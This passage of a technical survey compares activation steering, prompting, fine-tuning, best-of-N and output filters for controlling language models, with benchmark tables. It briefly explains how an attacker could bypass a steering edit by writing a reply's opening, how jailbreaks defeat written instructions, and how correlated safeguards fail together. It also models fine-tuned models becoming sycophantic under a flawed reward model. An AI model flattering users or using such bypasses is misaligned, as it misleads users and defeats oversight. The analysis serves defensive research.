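| Mean-difference vector | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Single trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
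| Single vector trained on preferences (RePS) | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Prompt-imitating edit at all layers | 0.87 | 1.12 |

The original benchmark ranked prompting first and fine-tuning second, but later methods have changed the order. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of replies with and without a concept. RePS narrowed the gap to prompting on models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. When used to suppress a concept, it also withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated a written instruction, since a user's text cannot remove the vector.

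Sparse autoencoders may also be better than their scores suggest. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. It sets the steering strength separately for each feature, because different features may work best at different strengths.

These rankings are weak evidence about RLHF, because fine-tuning in AxBench means training on 72 example replies per concept, and the concepts come from a list of autoencoder features. A method that makes a model mention a topic also may not make it honest.

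### Broad aims and exact wording

Steering falls behind prompting as the target becomes more specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* with targets at three levels of detail. In one example, the model must express autonomy at level 1, do so through self-directed choice at level 2, and use the word "self-authored" at level 3. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's scores for personality traits. Each score runs from 0 to 4 and combines expression of the target, instruction-following and fluency.

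| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Written instruction | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

At the first two levels, the vectors matched or nearly matched the instruction, and RePS did better at level 2. At level 3, the mean-difference vector had no effect. The decline at level 3 was similar for sentiment and language style, and in two other models. On Gemma, the instruction averaged 3.10 across all levels and domains, RePS 2.56 and the mean-difference vector 1.98. The study did not test fine-tuning.

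Constrained decoding also works best at level 3, where a program can check whether a reply contains "self-authored" and a mask can block the end marker until the word appears. At level 1, a mask is useless because no program can check whether a reply expresses autonomy, but a vector works well.

### Why prompts do better, and steering that copies them

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how an instruction changes a model's activations by running the same reply with and without it. The changes were large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector moves every token equally. Their prompt-imitating edit lets the activation set the strength:

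h_new = h + α · max(0, w · h + c) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and c are learned in training. If w · h + c is 0.8, the software adds 0.8αz, and if it is −0.3, the software adds nothing. Training brings the edited activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces, using only replies in which the prompt worked.

The tests covered three unwanted traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The comparison used the strength at which each method left text as coherent as prompting did. On Llama-3.2-3B, prompting scored 91.5 out of 100 for the traits. At a single layer, a mean-difference vector scored 28.9, and the prompt-imitating edit, which varies its strength from token to token, scored 66.8. At all layers the edit reached 92.5, but a constant vector trained in the same way reached 95.8. Training at all layers therefore accounts for most of the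 improvement on this model, and varying the strength matters mainly when editing a single layer.

The edit worked less well for formatting instructions such as "Include two sections". A single direction can represent "use sections" but not how many. Across four models, a prompt alone produced the right format 62% to 86% of the time, and the single-layer edit alone 55% to 66%. Together they reached 83% to 93%, though coherence fell by up to six points out of 100.

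Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, explain how editing one token can have the same effect as adding a prompt token. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values it reads from earlier tokens. Suppose it reads two tokens with weight 1 each and values 0 and 2, giving an output of 1. Adding a prompt token with weight 2 and value 5 raises the output to (0 + 2 + 10)/4 = 3. Editing the second token to have weight 3 and value 4 instead gives the same output, (0 + 12)/4 = 3. The theorem covers one attention head and holds the other activations fixed. The same edit may not reproduce the prompt token's effect when a later token gives different weights to the earlier ones.

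This led them to edit only the last prompt token, or a span of five tokens starting there. On four models and five tasks, these short edits often kept much of the control of continuous steering and harmed general ability less. Two of the tasks required the model to reason before formatting its final answer, so the edit affected text generated long after it ended. Prompting did well on sentiment and politeness, but steering did better on safety. A brief edit probably makes a model refuse by changing how its reply opens, so an attacker who writes the opening could bypass the edit.

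### Preference training, best-of-N and editing on one dataset

Few of these comparisons include preference training. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. One exception is *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026), which compares DPO, best-of-N and activation editing on Hermes3-8B, using 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

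One method trains a small network to predict the final reward from the model's internal state. The training includes the Bradley-Terry loss, so that preferred replies score higher than rejected ones. At each token, the method then moves the internal state 100 small steps in the direction that most increases the predicted reward. RE-Control is an earlier version without the preference loss, and CAST adds a steering vector only under certain conditions. Three language models judged how often each method's reply beat the reply that people had preferred.

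| Method | Llama as judge | DeepSeek as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.8% | 78.7% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 85.3% | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| CAST | 86.0% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| RE-Control | 85.5% | 84.0% | 73.1% |
| Pref-CTRL | 85.7% | 84.3% | 73.6% |

Two judges put DPO first and the third put it last. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate of 80% is about 2.5 points, so most of the differences are too small to rank the methods. On another model, Vicuna-7B, DPO beat Pref-CTRL with every judge, by 2 to 7 points. The experiment shows that the three approaches can give replies of similar quality, but it does not test how well they resist attacks.

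### Cost, access and who can undo the change

With quality this close, practical differences often decide the matter.

| | Fine-tuning | Best-of-N | Masks and output filters | Activation editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights, or a provider's training service | Several replies and a scorer | The sampler for a mask, finished replies for a filter | Hidden states |
| Extra cost per reply | None | N − 1 further replies, and scoring | Small for a mask, a classifier run for a filter | Almost none for a vector, large for a search at every token |
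| Reversal | Restore the old weights or remove the LoRA | Switch it off | Switch it off | Switch it off |
| Travels with copied weights | Yes | No | No | Only if stored as a bias |
| Who can remove it | Anyone who can train a copy | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on eight criteria, including reliability, specificity, efficiency and reversibility. They describe steering as highly specific, efficient and reversible, but say its overall guarantees are often weaker. They base the ratings on published results rather than new experiments, and call them "indicative rather than definitive".

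Of the ratings, the one for efficiency has the strongest evidence. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in under five minutes, and a fixed vector adds almost no computation to a reply. Finding a good layer and strength takes longer, and Pref-CTRL needs substantial computation because it runs 100 steps per token.

The claim of high specificity is harder to defend, because changing a single direction can also change untargeted behaviours. Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering damaged general knowledge, and *SteeringSafety* found large changes in untargeted behaviours. Ostermann and colleagues themselves list such side effects as an open problem.

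Unloading a LoRA restores the original model at once, just as switching off a steering vector does, and a team that has kept the old weights can undo full fine-tuning exactly. Text the model has already written remains, however. Zhu and Zhu's results suggest that a steered opening can keep influencing a conversation after steering has stopped, so a clean reversal also requires a new conversation.

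Decoding controls and activation edits are easy to reverse, which is also a weakness for safety. Someone who copies an open model's weights doesn't get the masks, filters or steering code used with them. The copy does keep the effects of fine-tuning, but a modest amount of further training can erode them.

### Training that anticipates best-of-N

Engineers usually train a model to give good single replies, even if they plan to generate several and keep one. Balashankar and colleagues show that this can be the wrong goal. Suppose model A's replies always beat 70% of a reference model's replies, while model B's beat 95% of them a third of the time and only 40% otherwise. A is better on average for single replies. With best-of-4, which draws four replies and keeps the best, B becomes the better choice because about 80% of the time at least one of its four replies beats 95% of the reference model's.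 If an attacker draws four replies and keeps the worst, A is much better.

Their framework, InfAlign, adapts RLHF to the way the model will run:

1. The software replaces each reply's reward with u, the share of the reference model's replies that it beats, estimated from 100 samples per prompt.
2. It transforms u to suit the selection method. For best-of-4, e^(10u) works well, and for an attacker who keeps the worst of four, −e^(−10u).
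3. It runs ordinary RLHF on the transformed reward.

The transformation e^(10u) turns 0.40 into about 55, 0.70 into 1,100 and 0.95 into 13,400. Model B's average is then about 4,500, four times A's, so training favours B. The negative version penalises poor replies heavily, so it favours A.

Balashankar and colleagues tested this on PaLM-2, a Google model. Win rates with best-of-4 rose by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries, compared with the best existing training methods. Harmlessness, measured on the worst of four replies, improved by up to 5%. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the results and agreed with human choices about 77% of the time.

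Engineers can get this gain only if they know how the model will run. Model B would be a poor choice for a service that later drops best-of-4 to save money. The theory also uses one reward model for both training and selection, so it does not account for errors that the two steps share.

### Steering during training

Engineers can also edit activations during fine-tuning to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy. In preventive steering, engineers add the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during training and remove it afterwards.

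Suppose a model's activations have a projection of 2 onto a flattery direction, and fitting the flattering training examples requires a projection of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the projection is 5. If the software instead adds 3 along that direction during training, the projection is already 5, so training doesn't push the weights to change in that direction. When the software stops adding 3, the projection returns to 2.

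Concept ablation fine-tuning blocks the change instead of supplying it, by projecting the flattery direction out of the activations during training. The activations then have no component along that direction, whatever the weights are. Changing the weights to increase flattery along it therefore doesn't lower the loss, so training doesn't push the weights that way. After training, the software stops removing the direction.

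Both methods require engineers to identify the direction in advance. If flattery also has a second direction, or if later layers can produce it without the first, training can still teach the model to flatter. Testers therefore have to remove the edit and then measure the trait itself, not just the projection onto the known direction.

A model's weights and an edit to its activations can also be trained together for an ordinary task. Adila and colleagues found that the two then tend to learn the same directions, which wastes much of the extra capacity. To prevent this, the researchers force the activation edit to be at right angles to the weight update. Across nine combinations of model and test, their method scored higher than every other method in three and tied for the lead in two. Most of the gains were under one point, so training both is worth trying but doesn't reliably improve results.

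### When layers fail together

Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If a trained model gives one harmful reply in 1,000, a filter misses 1% of harmful replies, and the failures are independent, then one reply in 100,000 is harmful and gets past the filter.

Fine-tuning and output filtering do not fail independently if both rely on the same scorer. Suppose 5% of a model's replies are harmful and the scorer detects nine-tenths of them. Training against that scorer can remove nearly all of the detected ones, leaving about 0.5% of replies harmful. A filter that uses the same scorer then catches almost nothing, because the remaining harmful replies are the ones the scorer misses. A different filter that also detects nine-tenths of harmful replies, but whose errors are unrelated to the scorer's, would reduce the rate to about 0.05%.

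Best-of-N selection can make an error worse if it uses the same faulty reward model as fine-tuning. With the reward model that overrates flattery, fine-tuning at β = 1 produces a model that flatters 71% of the time, and best-of-4 raises this to 99.3%. With correct scores, best-of-4 would return the honest reply 75% of the time from the same fine-tuned model. Pref-CTRL is vulnerable to the same problem as best-of-N because its network learns from a reward model's scores. Editing activations doesn't provide an independent check if the training signal for the edits comes from the reward model used in fine-tuning.

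Separate scorers can still fail on the same prompts, and an attacker will look for those prompts. Suppose two filters both miss the same 1% of attack prompts, perhaps those written in an unusual code, and each independently misses 1% of the rest. Each filter alone then misses about 2%. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.04%, but the true rate is about 1%, roughly 25 times higher.

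Layers are more likely to fail independently when they use different information. A grammar mask uses no learned scorer, so flattery or a jailbreak cannot make it permit a forbidden function call. VALID's guide model never receives the user's prompt. Testers can measure this independence by running the same attacks against each layer alone and against both together. If the joint failure rate is well above the product of the separate rates, the second layer adds less protection than its separate failure rate suggests.
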